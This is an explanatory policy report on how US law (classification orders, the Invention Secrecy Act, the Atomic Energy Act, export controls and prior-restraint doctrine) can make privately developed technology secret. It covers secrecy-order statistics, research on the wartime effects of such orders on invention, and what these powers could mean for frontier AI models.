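# Government secrecy orders over private technology and what they imply for frontier AI

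## What does it take for a government to make private technology secret?

A government makes private technology secret when it forbids people to disclose something they invented themselves, often with their own money and without a government contract. The United States has done this with inventions in patent applications and information about nuclear weapons, and it has tried to do it with civilian work on ciphers. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now raises the same issue because private companies build nearly all of these models. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a possible law that would let government agencies classify AI research even when the researchers work outside government.

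Such a law would have to be new, because the familiar system of Confidential, Secret and Top Secret does not reach most private work.

### Ordinary classification

US officials classify information under a presidential order, and no general statute tells them what to classify. *The Protection of Classified Information* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) traces the practice to a 1940 order by Franklin Roosevelt about military and naval installations. Roosevelt cited a specific statute as his authority, while later presidents have cited the Constitution and the laws in general. The Supreme Court has remarked more than once that the power comes mainly from the president's role as commander in chief. President Barack Obama signed the current order, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009, and neither of the next two administrations had replaced it as of the report's February 2023 update.

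The order allows an official to classify a piece of information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has the authority to classify, which the president, the vice president and agency heads hold and can pass down in writing.
- The information falls into one of eight categories. These include weapons systems, cryptology, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that bear on national security, and scientific, technological or economic matters that do so.
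- The official judges that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.

The expected damage sets the level. Plain "damage" makes information Confidential, "serious" damage makes it Secret, and "exceptionally grave" damage makes it Top Secret.

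An AI company's unreleased model could easily meet the first three conditions. If the model finds flaws in software that banks and power stations run, it clearly bears on national security, and an official could easily describe the damage. But the model fails the fourth condition if the company paid for the training and owns the result. In that case, an official who thinks the model is dangerous has no power under this order to mark it Secret.

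A government contract can make a company's work subject to classification. Under *Executive Order 13526*, a contractor, licensee or grantee of an agency who produces information that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it promptly to the agency concerned, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. So a model that a company trains for the Pentagon may be classified, while a similar model it trained for commercial customers stays outside the classification system.

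The order also limits officials' power to classify. They may not classify information to restrain competition or hide a mistake, nor may they classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. They must set an end date for each classification, normally within 10 years and at most 25, with exceptions for the identities of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Anyone with authorised access who thinks a classification is improper may challenge it before an impartial official or panel, then appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies.

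### Four instruments that reach private work

To silence people who owe it nothing, the government needs some other instrument. It has four.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Can that person contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy order | Someone applies for a patent, and a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security | The applicant and those who take over the applicant's rights | Yes, by appeal to the Secretary of Commerce; the applicant can also claim compensation |
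| Secrecy by statute for a whole subject | The information fits the legal definition; no official has to decide anything | Anyone who has the information, including the person who first thought of it | There is no individual order to appeal; the person can challenge the law in court if the government sues or prosecutes |
| Export control | Someone wants to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad or, in some cases, to share them with foreigners at home | The would-be exporter | Partly: the exporter can apply for a licence, and can sue if the rule restricts speech |
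| Informal pressure or cooperation | An official asks, or the developers themselves see a danger | Nobody in law; in practice, those who agree | The person can refuse, but has no ruling to appeal |

Patent secrecy orders are the most heavily used formal way to make individual inventions secret. The U.S. Code, under *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, lets the Patent Office impose secrecy even when the government has no property interest in the invention, a power the Federation of American Scientists calls remarkable on its *Invention Secrecy* page. But the order attaches to a patent application, so the Patent Office cannot impose one on a company that keeps its methods as trade secrets and never files.

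Congress has made a whole subject secret only once. Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, describes the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information, in a legal category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's definition of *Restricted Data* covers "all information" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it. Unlike classification by executive order, the definition applies no matter who owns the information. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a bomb design at home has produced secret information, which lawyers call "born secret".

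Export controls can restrict publishing as well as shipments of goods, since anything that appears in a journal or online reaches foreigners too. Mark and Scher recount the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project in the 1990s. At the time, US law listed encryption software alongside munitions and required a licence to export it. Bernstein sued, complaining that he was not free to teach his own algorithm, present it at conferences or post it to online discussion groups.

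Cooperation can be as effective as any of these, and in the nuclear case it came first. Quist recounts that in February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to withhold papers on uranium fission, because he feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb. The first attempt failed, partly because the leading French group did not cooperate. When the scientists raised the matter with a government committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that they impose whatever censorship they felt necessary; the government would do nothing. By June a committee of scientists was reviewing fission papers before publication. It promised authors that their work would eventually appear under its original date, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. One of the papers that scientists had already withheld showed that graphite would work well inside a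 nuclear reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead.

That was an unusually favourable case, with few people in the field and a common enemy. Cooperation between companies and a government is less clearly voluntary, because a request from an official puts pressure on a company even when it has no legal force. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, invites AI developers to give the government early access to some of their most capable models, and it expressly states that its terms do not authorise compulsory licensing. The law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, nevertheless advised clients that taking part "may become an industry norm". A company that feels unable to refuse is in one respect in a weaker position than an inventor under a secrecy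 order, who can at least appeal.

### Prior restraint

Any instrument that stops people from publishing is subject to the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. A *prior restraint* is a government ban on speech before it takes place, whether by statute, court order or some other official act. American law treats prior restraints much more severely than penalties imposed afterwards. Courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional, and the government has to overcome that presumption.

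The leading early case, *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), concerned a newspaper rather than military secrets. A Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper, and a judge used it to bar future issues of *The Saturday Press*, a viciously antisemitic Minneapolis paper that accused the mayor and the police chief of taking orders from gangsters. The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four, in a decision that Princeton University's *Prior Restraint of Expression* reproduces in edited form. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes conceded that the protection against prior restraint had limits, but said that courts had recognised them only in "exceptional cases". In his famous wartime examples, a government might stop someone from obstructing military recruitment, or from publishing the sailing dates of troop transports or the number and location of troops.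 He also mentioned obscenity and incitement to violence.

These examples don't amount to a test. According to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, the Court did little more than assert that exceptions exist. Still, the sailing dates illustrate the idea well enough. If someone publishes a date on Monday, an enemy submarine can be waiting on Thursday, so very little has to happen between the publication and the deaths.

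Forty years later the government asked the courts to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decision-making on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In an unsigned opinion of only a few sentences, the Court repeated that prior restraints carry a "heavy presumption" against their validity and found that the government had not met its burden. It did not explain what would have met that burden. The Justices in the majority discussed that question in separate opinions and did not agree among themselves.

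Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed almost no restraints on the press. Justice William Brennan would have allowed one only if the government proved that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a transport already at sea. He was willing to suppose that the exception might extend in peacetime to information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, but the government had not even alleged anything of the kind.

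The phrase later writers usually quote as the test comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion, which Justice Byron White joined. Stewart was convinced that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he voted against it because he could not say that disclosure of any of them would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Only two of the nine Justices signed the opinion containing this standard. It has had more influence than that suggests, with some justification, because the vote was six to three and the government would have won if Stewart and White had both sided with it.

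White's separate opinion, which Stewart joined, matters for anyone considering a new secrecy law. The government had asked for an injunction without pointing to any statute that authorised one. White was unwilling to grant it "at least in the absence of" authorisation from Congress, which leaves open whether he would have granted it with that authorisation. He also warned the newspapers that defeating an injunction did not make them immune from criminal prosecution once they had published.

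The Pentagon Papers dispute concerned leaked government documents, whereas an inventor or AI researcher who publishes original work is disclosing information that never belonged to the government.

### What there is to keep secret about a model

"Making a model secret" could mean hiding any of several things, and the law and the practical difficulties vary with each.

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them can run it. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect them, because weights instruct a machine and do not express ideas between people. No Supreme Court ruling settles the question. Weights are files, so a company can lock them up, but one successful theft is enough to lose control of them. Most of the effort to keep weights secret goes into guarding those that companies already want to keep private. DiMolfetta (2026),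 in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that a presidential directive told agencies to protect frontier models and the data centres behind them from foreign adversaries.

By contrast, people write down *training methods*, argue about them and teach them in graduate courses, so Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects them, though perhaps less strongly when the work is commercial. A ban on publishing them would be a classic prior restraint. They are also harder to contain than a file, because an engineer who changes jobs takes the knowledge along without copying anything.

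A model's *outputs* do not exist until someone asks for them, so no official can review them all in advance. To keep dangerous answers from spreading, a government would have to limit who may use the model or what the company lets it answer. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat much of a model's output as the user's speech.

Ordinary classification can apply to test results. A company's own measurements of its model belong to the company, but if a government agency runs the tests, the government has produced the results, which meets the fourth condition of Executive Order 13526. Executive Order 14409 already calls for a classified process to measure the hacking abilities of AI models, with officials sharing their assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company could therefore have no right to see the government's findings about a model it owns.

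Finally, a government might want to keep the model's *existence* secret. A developer can do this without a secrecy law by not mentioning a model it has not released. Anthropic instead previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find complicated software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them, in April 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. To keep such a model unknown, a government would also have to keep employees, customers and testers quiet, and silence can reveal that something is being hidden. Quist notes that a Soviet physicist saw how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

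## How does a patent secrecy order work?

A patent is an exchange. An inventor describes an invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, the government publishes the description, and the inventor gets a temporary right to stop others from using the invention. A secrecy order halts this exchange after the government has received the description. The government then neither publishes the description nor grants the patent, and it restricts what the inventor may tell others about the invention.

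### From a wartime measure to a permanent law

Congress first created this power in 1917, when it let the Commissioner of Patents keep an invention secret until the end of the First World War if disclosure might help the enemy. Congress revived the power in 1940, at first for two years and then for the rest of the Second World War. The Army and Navy set up a board to advise the Patent Office on which inventions to keep secret. The office lifted more than 6,500 orders after 1945, but the Cold War brought new ones, and by 1951 nearly 2,400 were in force.

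Those orders were about to lapse. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), the United States was preparing to sign a peace treaty with Japan, which would have ended the legal state of war and released every application still under an order. Congress responded with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which President Harry Truman signed in February 1952 and which is now sections 181 to 188 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code. The Act made the power to issue secrecy orders permanent because Congress reasoned that people also invent things useful in war during peacetime.

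For almost three decades the Act's peacetime rules had little effect. An order in force during a national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends, and the emergency Truman declared in 1950 lasted until 1978. Agencies did not have to start justifying each order every year until 1979.

### One application, step by step

Suppose an engineer with no government contract applies for a patent on a new radar component. The Patent Office screens the application, as it does every other, against a list of sensitive technologies called the Patent Security Category Review List. Only a few dozen of the office's roughly 10,000 employees work on its duties under the Invention Secrecy Act, according to a court declaration by Robert Stoll, a former Commissioner, reported in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

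The engineer can't consult the list, because the current version is secret. The government has released the 1971 edition, which Nestor reports included chemical warfare agents but also solar photovoltaic generators, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare. It has also released the 2009 edition, but with everything blacked out except the broad headings, which match those of 1971. Both editions have a heading for "Computers", but that doesn't settle whether the Act could apply to an AI model. The application form has a box about secrecy orders, but the regulation it cites doesn't explain what might count as a threat to national security.

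A radar component would probably interest the military, so the Patent Office refers the application to the Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), a Pentagon office. According to its *Patent Security Reviews*, DTSA circulates applications electronically to the armed services and defence agencies, then sends the Patent Office their collective recommendation. The Department of Energy and any other agency the president designates can also review applications. Each reviewer must sign a dated acknowledgment, according to *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a guide to the statute by the law firm Sierra IP Law.

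The reviewing agency decides whether disclosure would be detrimental to national security, and it does not need a judge's approval. If the agency's head finds that it would, the Commissioner "must issue a secrecy order", according to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

The order can take one of three forms:

- A Type 1 order mainly prevents unlawful exports. The engineer could still share the design for legitimate business purposes and apply for patents in certain other countries.
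- A Type 2 order covers applications that contain classified information, and requires the applicant to treat them like any other classified material.
- A Type 3 order, also called a general secrecy order, covers cases that the first two do not fit. It usually forbids disclosure to anyone who did not already know about the invention, including the applicant's own employees.

The examination continues under the order but stops once the examiner finds that the invention qualifies for a patent. If the examiner rejects the application, the engineer must appeal to keep it pending, and the patent office will not normally schedule a hearing until the order ends.

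A peacetime order lasts for up to a year, and the Commissioner renews it whenever the agency gives notice that the national interest still requires secrecy. The law sets no limit on the number of renewals. *Invention Secrecy Orders Reach a 20 Year High* (Aftergood, 2014) gives the example of Gerald Ross, who applied in October 1977 for a patent on a way to defeat radar jamming and received it in June 2014, nearly 37 years later. In wartime, an order stays in effect without renewal until a year after hostilities end.

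The engineer can petition the Patent Office to lift the order, loosen it, or permit a particular disclosure. The office forwards the petition to the defence agency that wanted the order, and that agency decides whether to keep it. After a refusal, the engineer can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Patent Office. Nestor doubts that this often works, since applicants may not know why an agency objected. Hansen (2026), a patent attorney, adds in the video *Your patent sucks* that an applicant cannot simply ask a court to lift the order.

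More than 6,000 secrecy orders are in force, but the USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or permit disclosure. Many applicants are probably defence contractors who expected secrecy and have no reason to object. Petitioners must file on paper because the office considers the material too sensitive for its electronic filing system. USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) describes records kept in a locked vault that only cleared staff can enter.

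The Commissioner can rescind an order once the agencies that requested it report that disclosure is no longer detrimental. The applicant may then get a patent, but by then it may be worth little. The government lifted 77 orders in fiscal 2018. When the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) asked whether any of those inventions had since received patents, the Patent Office had no record of any that had.

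### Penalties and the foreign filing licence

If the engineer discloses the invention without permission, the Commissioner can treat the application as abandoned. The engineer then loses the chance of a patent and any claim to compensation. Anyone who knows about the order and willfully breaks it also commits a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

The law requires a licence to file a patent application abroad for an invention made in the United States, so that inventors cannot avoid this process by applying in another country first. A US application counts as a request for that licence. Applicants who want to file abroad before filing at home, or sooner than the usual process allows, must petition for one. Filing abroad without a licence carries the same criminal penalties as breaking a secrecy order, although someone who did so by mistake can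 ask for a retroactive licence.

Far more applicants deal with the licence than receive a secrecy order. The USPTO expects 7,318 petitions a year under both parts of the law, and only 26 of them concern secrecy orders.

### The gap before filing

The Act applies only once someone files a patent application, and an inventor may legally publish first. US patent law lets inventors apply up to a year after their own publication. If the engineer describes the radar component in a journal in January and files in June, the Patent Office has little left to keep secret. The director of the National Security Agency acknowledged in 1979 that if one inventor who had received an order had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order" (quoted in Nestor).

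Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, which changed the patent rules in 2013, has made the problem worse. The Act gives priority to whoever files first and lets inventors use or sell an invention abroad in the year before filing without losing their US rights. It also rewards early publication, because publishing first can keep a rival's later disclosure from blocking the patent.

The 2013 change matters less than this suggests, because the older law already let inventors file up to a year after publishing anywhere in the world. But many other countries have no such grace period or a much stricter one, so a company that wants patents in Europe or China will usually not publish until it has filed. The Act therefore works best on inventors who want international patents, and it cannot stop someone who only wants to publish.

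### How many orders are there?

The table below shows annual figures that FAS obtains from the Patent Office and publishes in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The figures cover US fiscal years, which end on 30 September. A "John Doe" order applies to an invention in which the government has no ownership or funding interest.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Orders in effect at year's end** | 5,915 | 5,976 | 6,057 | 6,155 | 6,471 |
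| **New orders** | 45 | 61 | 87 | 125 | 356 |
| **Orders rescinded** | 8 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 40 |
| **John Doe orders** | 21 | 29 | 1 | 25 | 0 |
| *New orders by sponsor:* | | | | | |
| Navy | 33 | 41 | 70 | 55 | 168 |
| Air Force | 4 | 7 | 6 | 43 | 113 |
| Army | 2 | 9 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| DTSA | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 46 |
| Department of Energy | 6 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| National Security Agency | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
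| NASA and DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Foreign origin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The number of secrecy orders in effect keeps growing because agencies add them much faster than they lift them. From 2020 to 2024, agencies issued 674 orders and rescinded 81. Slightly more than half of the new orders were Type 1, which is aimed at exports and does not impose complete silence. The growth began before 2020, and FAS (2016) reported 5,680 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2016.

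Private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders over the five years, or about 11 percent, which is consistent with Nestor's claim that the vast majority of orders fall on government inventors and contractors. The claim doesn't hold for every year, however. Private inventors received 43 of the 85 new orders in fiscal 2018, according to the FAS, and nearly half of those in 2020 and 2021. They received one in 2022 and none in 2024.

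New secrecy orders rose from 125 in 2023 to 356 in 2024, and there seems to be no public explanation for the increase. None of the 356 was a John Doe order, which rules out a campaign against private inventors. The Navy accounts for 113 of the additional 231 orders, the Air Force for 70 and DTSA for 44. Type 2 orders on classified material from US applicants rose from 8 to 94. Defence contractors may have tried to patent more classified work that year, or reviewers may have cleared a backlog, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

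The jump may have been temporary. The FAS's published series ends with 2024, but Hansen gives 6,543 orders in effect and 18 John Doe orders for fiscal 2025. An unsigned web article, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), gives the same two figures and adds that the government imposed 102 new orders and lifted 30. The article is a poor source because it is dated before the year it describes, but its numbers fit the official 2024 total, since 6,471 plus 102 minus 30 is 6,543. Hansen and the article probably both draw on a genuine Patent Office release, though that release has not been found. No figures for fiscal 2026 appear to be public yet.

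Secrecy orders are rare. The Patent Office's director, Squires (2026), told Congress that the office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025. If the count of 102 new orders is right, about one application in 4,700 led to an order. IPWatchdog gives a lower rate of about 50 orders per 600,000 applications a year, which matches 2020 but is well below the figures for later years.

As the FAS noted when it published the 2013 figures, the number of secrecy orders does not show whether an agency was right to block an invention, whether the inventor objected, or what harm followed.

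### What can an inventor recover?

The Act entitles inventors to compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. Once the examiner has found the invention patentable, an inventor can apply to the agency that requested the order, even while the order is in force. If the two sides can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. Alternatively, the inventor can wait until the order ends and the patent issues, then go directly to the Court of Federal Claims.

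Inventors find it hard to prove that a secrecy order caused them a loss. A company normally shows what an invention is worth by pointing to customers, investors or licensing deals, but the order prevents an inventor from seeking any of these. James Constant, a Californian whose radar work was under an order from 1969 to 1971, claimed that he had lost financing and licensing opportunities and had been unable to demonstrate his invention. The Court of Claims accepted in 1980 that such losses could support a claim, as Sierra IP Law recounts, but after a trial he received nothing because the evidence of damage was too speculative.

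Inventors can't avoid the problem by relying on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Hornback v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court held that the Act's compensation scheme was the only remedy. A House of Representatives committee had concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real".

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic are among the few private inventors known to have recovered any money. In 2007 the couple applied for a patent on a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles by spraying liquid from the back of the plane. The government made the invention secret in 2009. According to their lawyer, FBI agents came to their home to warn them against disclosing it.

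After trying for years to resolve the matter with the agencies, they sued the Air Force on 14 May 2014. They sought compensation and argued that the order violated their constitutional rights. The government then lifted the order, and on 22 September 2015 a judge dismissed part of the case. The two sides settled the rest on 1 December for $63,000, as court papers published by the Federation of American Scientists show.

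This is a small sum for an invention that the government considered important enough to keep secret for years. But the parties negotiated it, and no judge assessed what the invention was worth or what the couple had lost, so the settlement does little to help other inventors value their claims.

### Why has no court ruled on free speech?

A secrecy order on a private inventor looks like a textbook prior restraint, but no court has decided whether the Act violates the First Amendment. Nestor searched legal databases in March 2025 and found only two secrecy-order cases that raised the question, the Damnjanovics' suit and *Clark v. United States*, in which the plaintiff could not identify any secrecy order on his application.

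The couple asked the court to declare that the order violated their freedom of speech, but the judge did not rule on that claim. A federal court will hear a claim only if the plaintiff has *standing*, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. The government had already lifted the order, so the couple were free to speak and a declaration would have changed nothing. The judge agreed with the Air Force that their injury was in the past.

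Suing before an order arrives is no easier. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a man whom police had put in a chokehold could not seek a ban on chokeholds, because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. Likewise, an inventor who cannot see the screening list would struggle to show that an order was likely.

The remaining option is to sue while the order is in force, when the injury is real and continuing. Courts can hear such cases in private. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a physicist sought compensation for a secret method of evading radar, and a federal appeals court held that a closed trial could go ahead if it posed no serious risk of revealing military secrets. But the government can invoke the *state secrets privilege*, which lets it withhold evidence and can lead a judge to dismiss the whole case. An inventor may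 already have brought a free speech claim in a case that remains under seal.

The government can also end a free speech challenge at any point by lifting the order, as the National Security Agency did in 1978 after two cryptography inventors, George Davida and Carl Nicolai, protested publicly. Even when there are good reasons to lift an order, doing so removes the inventor's standing to challenge whether the government had the right to impose it. Nestor suggests that Congress could preserve an inventor's standing after an order ends, or make it easier for judges to review orders while the material is still secret.

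In *Farag v. DTRA* (2007), an inventor sued the government for refusing to impose a secrecy order on his own method of enriching uranium. The judge called the danger that someone would misuse his patent application "too remote and generalized" to give him standing. Nestor sees this remark as a hint of how a court might rule on a secrecy order, and thinks it calls all such orders into question. But the judge was only deciding whether Farag could force the government to act, and a judge reviewing a real order would have an agency's specific finding to consider. Nestor concludes, more cautiously and more convincingly, that the Act as a whole may well be constitutional because some inventions are dangerous enough to justify a restraint, but that applying it to a particular private inventor might not be.

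### The 2012 proposal to protect "economic security"

In April 2012, at the direction of Congress, the Patent Office asked the public whether the government should also withhold patents whose publication would harm the nation's economic security. The aim was to stop foreign competitors from exploiting American inventions they read about in published applications. The office said it had no position.

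Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' work on government secrecy, objected to secrecy orders for economic security in *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for “Economic Security”*. He pointed out that almost any invention could affect economic security, so the new category would have no clear boundary. Applicants who feared foreign copying could already ask the patent office not to publish an application before granting the patent, and he thought an inventor could judge an invention's worth better than an official could.

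Aftergood's point about boundaries is the stronger one. A defence agency can at least ask whether an enemy could use a radar component, whereas nearly every patent worth having would help a competitor. However, a non-publication request only delays disclosure, because the office still publishes the invention when it grants the patent. The proposal was not adopted, and national security remains the only legal ground for an order.

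### Patent secrecy in other countries

Other countries have similar laws and honour one another's orders. In Britain, section 22 of the Patents Act 1977 lets the patent office restrict publication of an application that might endanger national security or public safety. The British government released its list of sensitive technologies in 2008 with few deletions, which Nestor takes as a sign that the United States did not need to black out so much of its own list a year later. Under a 1960 NATO agreement, DTSA explains, an inventor with an order in one member country can still apply for a patent in another, and that country will automatically impose a matching order. The United States also has separate agreements with countries that were outside NATO when they signed, including Japan, Australia, Sweden and South Korea.

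## What did compulsory patent secrecy do to invention?

Two studies found that secrecy orders reduced later invention, though each measured the effect indirectly. Orders are now so rare that their effect is hard to detect, but during the Second World War the Patent Office imposed about 11,200, roughly one for every 25 patents filed, and then lifted nearly all of them together. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that sudden release to measure how secrecy had affected invention. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000.

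### The wartime programme

Patent examiners sent any application that seemed to bear on national defence to a special division, where staff from four war agencies reviewed it. One agency's recommendation was enough to impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree before the patent office would lift it, and inventors could not appeal. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in place.

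The orders fell most heavily on a few fields. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, they covered 45 percent of those in cryptography, 38 percent in radar, and 29 percent in synthetic resins and rubber. In the peak year, they covered more than 60 percent in each of these fields.

On 30 August 1945 the Commissioner of Patents announced that all secrecy orders would end on 30 November unless an agency asked for an exception. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy. Gross leaves out patents from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, because they stayed secret long after the war. His results therefore don't cover the most closely guarded inventions.

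### Comparing long secrecy with short secrecy

Officials picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as they cited typical patents from the same field and year, which could make secrecy appear to help invention.

Gross instead compares long secrecy with short secrecy. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in spring 1945 stayed secret for a few months. He measures the gap between secret and open patents within each field and filing year, then looks at how that gap changed over the war:

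*effect of longer secrecy = (secret − open, filed in 1940) − (secret − open, filed in 1945)*

If officials chose inventions in the same way throughout the war, their preference for important ones cancels out. Gross found no sign in the agencies' records that the standard had changed. But the share of reviewed applications made secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945. If reviewers had become less choosy, the later secret patents would have been less important on average, and Gross would have underestimated the harm. But examiners may also have sent reviewers stronger applications. Gross also looked at about 13,000 patents that officials had reviewed but left open, and found no similar pattern.

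### Fewer later inventions

Both studies measure later invention mainly by counting patent citations. Examiners list earlier patents that resemble each new application, so an invention that many later patents cite has probably had many successors. Because examiners seem to have chosen nearly all the citations in the 1940s and 1950s, a citation from that period shows that two inventions were similar but not that one inventor learned from the other.

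Among secret patents whose owners had no government research contract, those from 1945 were 12.9 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to be cited at least once by 1979, after adjusting for the same difference among open patents. Gross describes this as a difference of nearly 15 percent, since about 86 percent of all patents were cited at least once. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), an earlier version of the study, found that the 1945 patents also received half of their citations two years sooner.

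Gross found no detectable effect among contractors of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the main wartime research agency, or in the sample as a whole. These contractors owned more than half of the secret patents, so the 15 percent figure describes a minority of those patents. Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, which may have kept follow-on work going. But they also had public money and a government customer, and Gross can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of permission to share.

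The loss was temporary. Patents with short secrecy received extra citations mainly from patents filed three or four years after them, and this advantage then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy led to a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions but did not make people forget the original ideas for good.

The Patent Office began printing citations only in February 1947, so the data omit any successors patented before then. Gross therefore traced 1,143 word stems, such as "radar" and "semiconductor", that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Among patents from non-contractors, new words from secret applications filed in 1940 spread less than other new words, but those from applications filed in 1943 and 1944 did not. This supports the citation result, though fewer than 100 of the stems came from secret patents.

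### Firms left the affected fields

Gross also asked whether secrecy orders changed what patent owners did after the war. He compared patenting in each field before and after the war among owners who had patented before 1940 and received at least one order. The table shows the estimated effect on an owner's chance of patenting at all in a field if officials made all of its wartime applications in that field secret, rather than none. The figures are percentage-point changes relative to 1930–34.

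| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| No war research contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| War research contract | +12* | +9* | +3* |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | −22* | −18* | −18* |

*\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.*

Some patent owners stopped patenting altogether. The effect was largest for those whose pre-war patents had all been in one field, probably because they had no other field to move into. To explain why firms did not return to their old fields after the orders ended in 1945, Gross suggests that those which had moved their researchers and equipment to other work found it costly to move back. The peacetime secrecy law of the early 1950s may also have discouraged them from returning.

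These firms may have gone on inventing and simply stopped applying for patents, as officials feared when they discussed a peacetime programme in August 1945. Gross thinks the firms did cut back on research, because small firms reacted most, even though large firms should find it easiest to switch from patents to trade secrets. This evidence is indirect, and the small-firm figures are also hard to interpret. A firm that filed only one wartime application in a field reaches a secrecy rate of 100 percent with a single order, and firms that file so rarely may be more likely to stop filing even without an order. Comparing each firm with its own pre-war record removes only part of this problem.

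Gross could not establish whether the country as a whole invented less. The fields with the most orders were growing quickly before and after the war. The 2019 version of the paper did find that newcomers' share of patents in those fields fell by nearly 10 percent after the war and took almost a decade to recover.

### Products kept off the market

An order could also stop a firm from selling an invention if the product would reveal the secret. Gross tested this with the catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer. He searched five editions for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles, 45 of them from secret patents. None of the 45 appeared in the 1944 edition and only one in 1946, compared with about 10 percent of the other terms. By 1949 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

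This is weak evidence about the size of the effect. At the normal rate, only four or five of the 45 terms would have appeared in the 1944 catalogue, so the result depends on a handful of missing words from one company. Du Pont may have held back its own products, been unable to sell other firms' inventions, or sold the products under vaguer names.

### Did the orders keep technology out of public view?

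Gross concludes that secrecy orders did keep inventions out of public view. He counted how often new words from patent titles appeared each year in the scanned books in Google Books. Until 1945, words from secret patents followed the same trend as other new words. Their use then jumped and stayed higher until at least 1955. Words from patents that officials had reviewed but did not make secret showed no such jump. He found a similar rise after 1945 when he searched the full text of other patents.

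This is good evidence that the technology stayed out of print during the war, but much weaker evidence that patent secrecy was the reason. The government was also classifying its own research, much of it in the same fields. Peace would have increased public interest in a technology like radar even without patent orders. In *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), NBER's summary of his working paper, Gross himself credits the orders only "as part of the security policies in place during the war".

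Gross's count of words in books shows only whether the orders kept information from the public, but their purpose was to keep it from enemies. A German engineer who had invented the same device, or a spy who had copied the drawings, would leave no trace in Google Books.

### Evidence from peacetime

De Rassenfosse and his co-authors wanted to compare secrecy with disclosure, whereas Gross had compared long periods of secrecy with short ones. They identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders the government later lifted. But they could not count citations to these inventions during the secret years, because nobody could see the patents to cite them.

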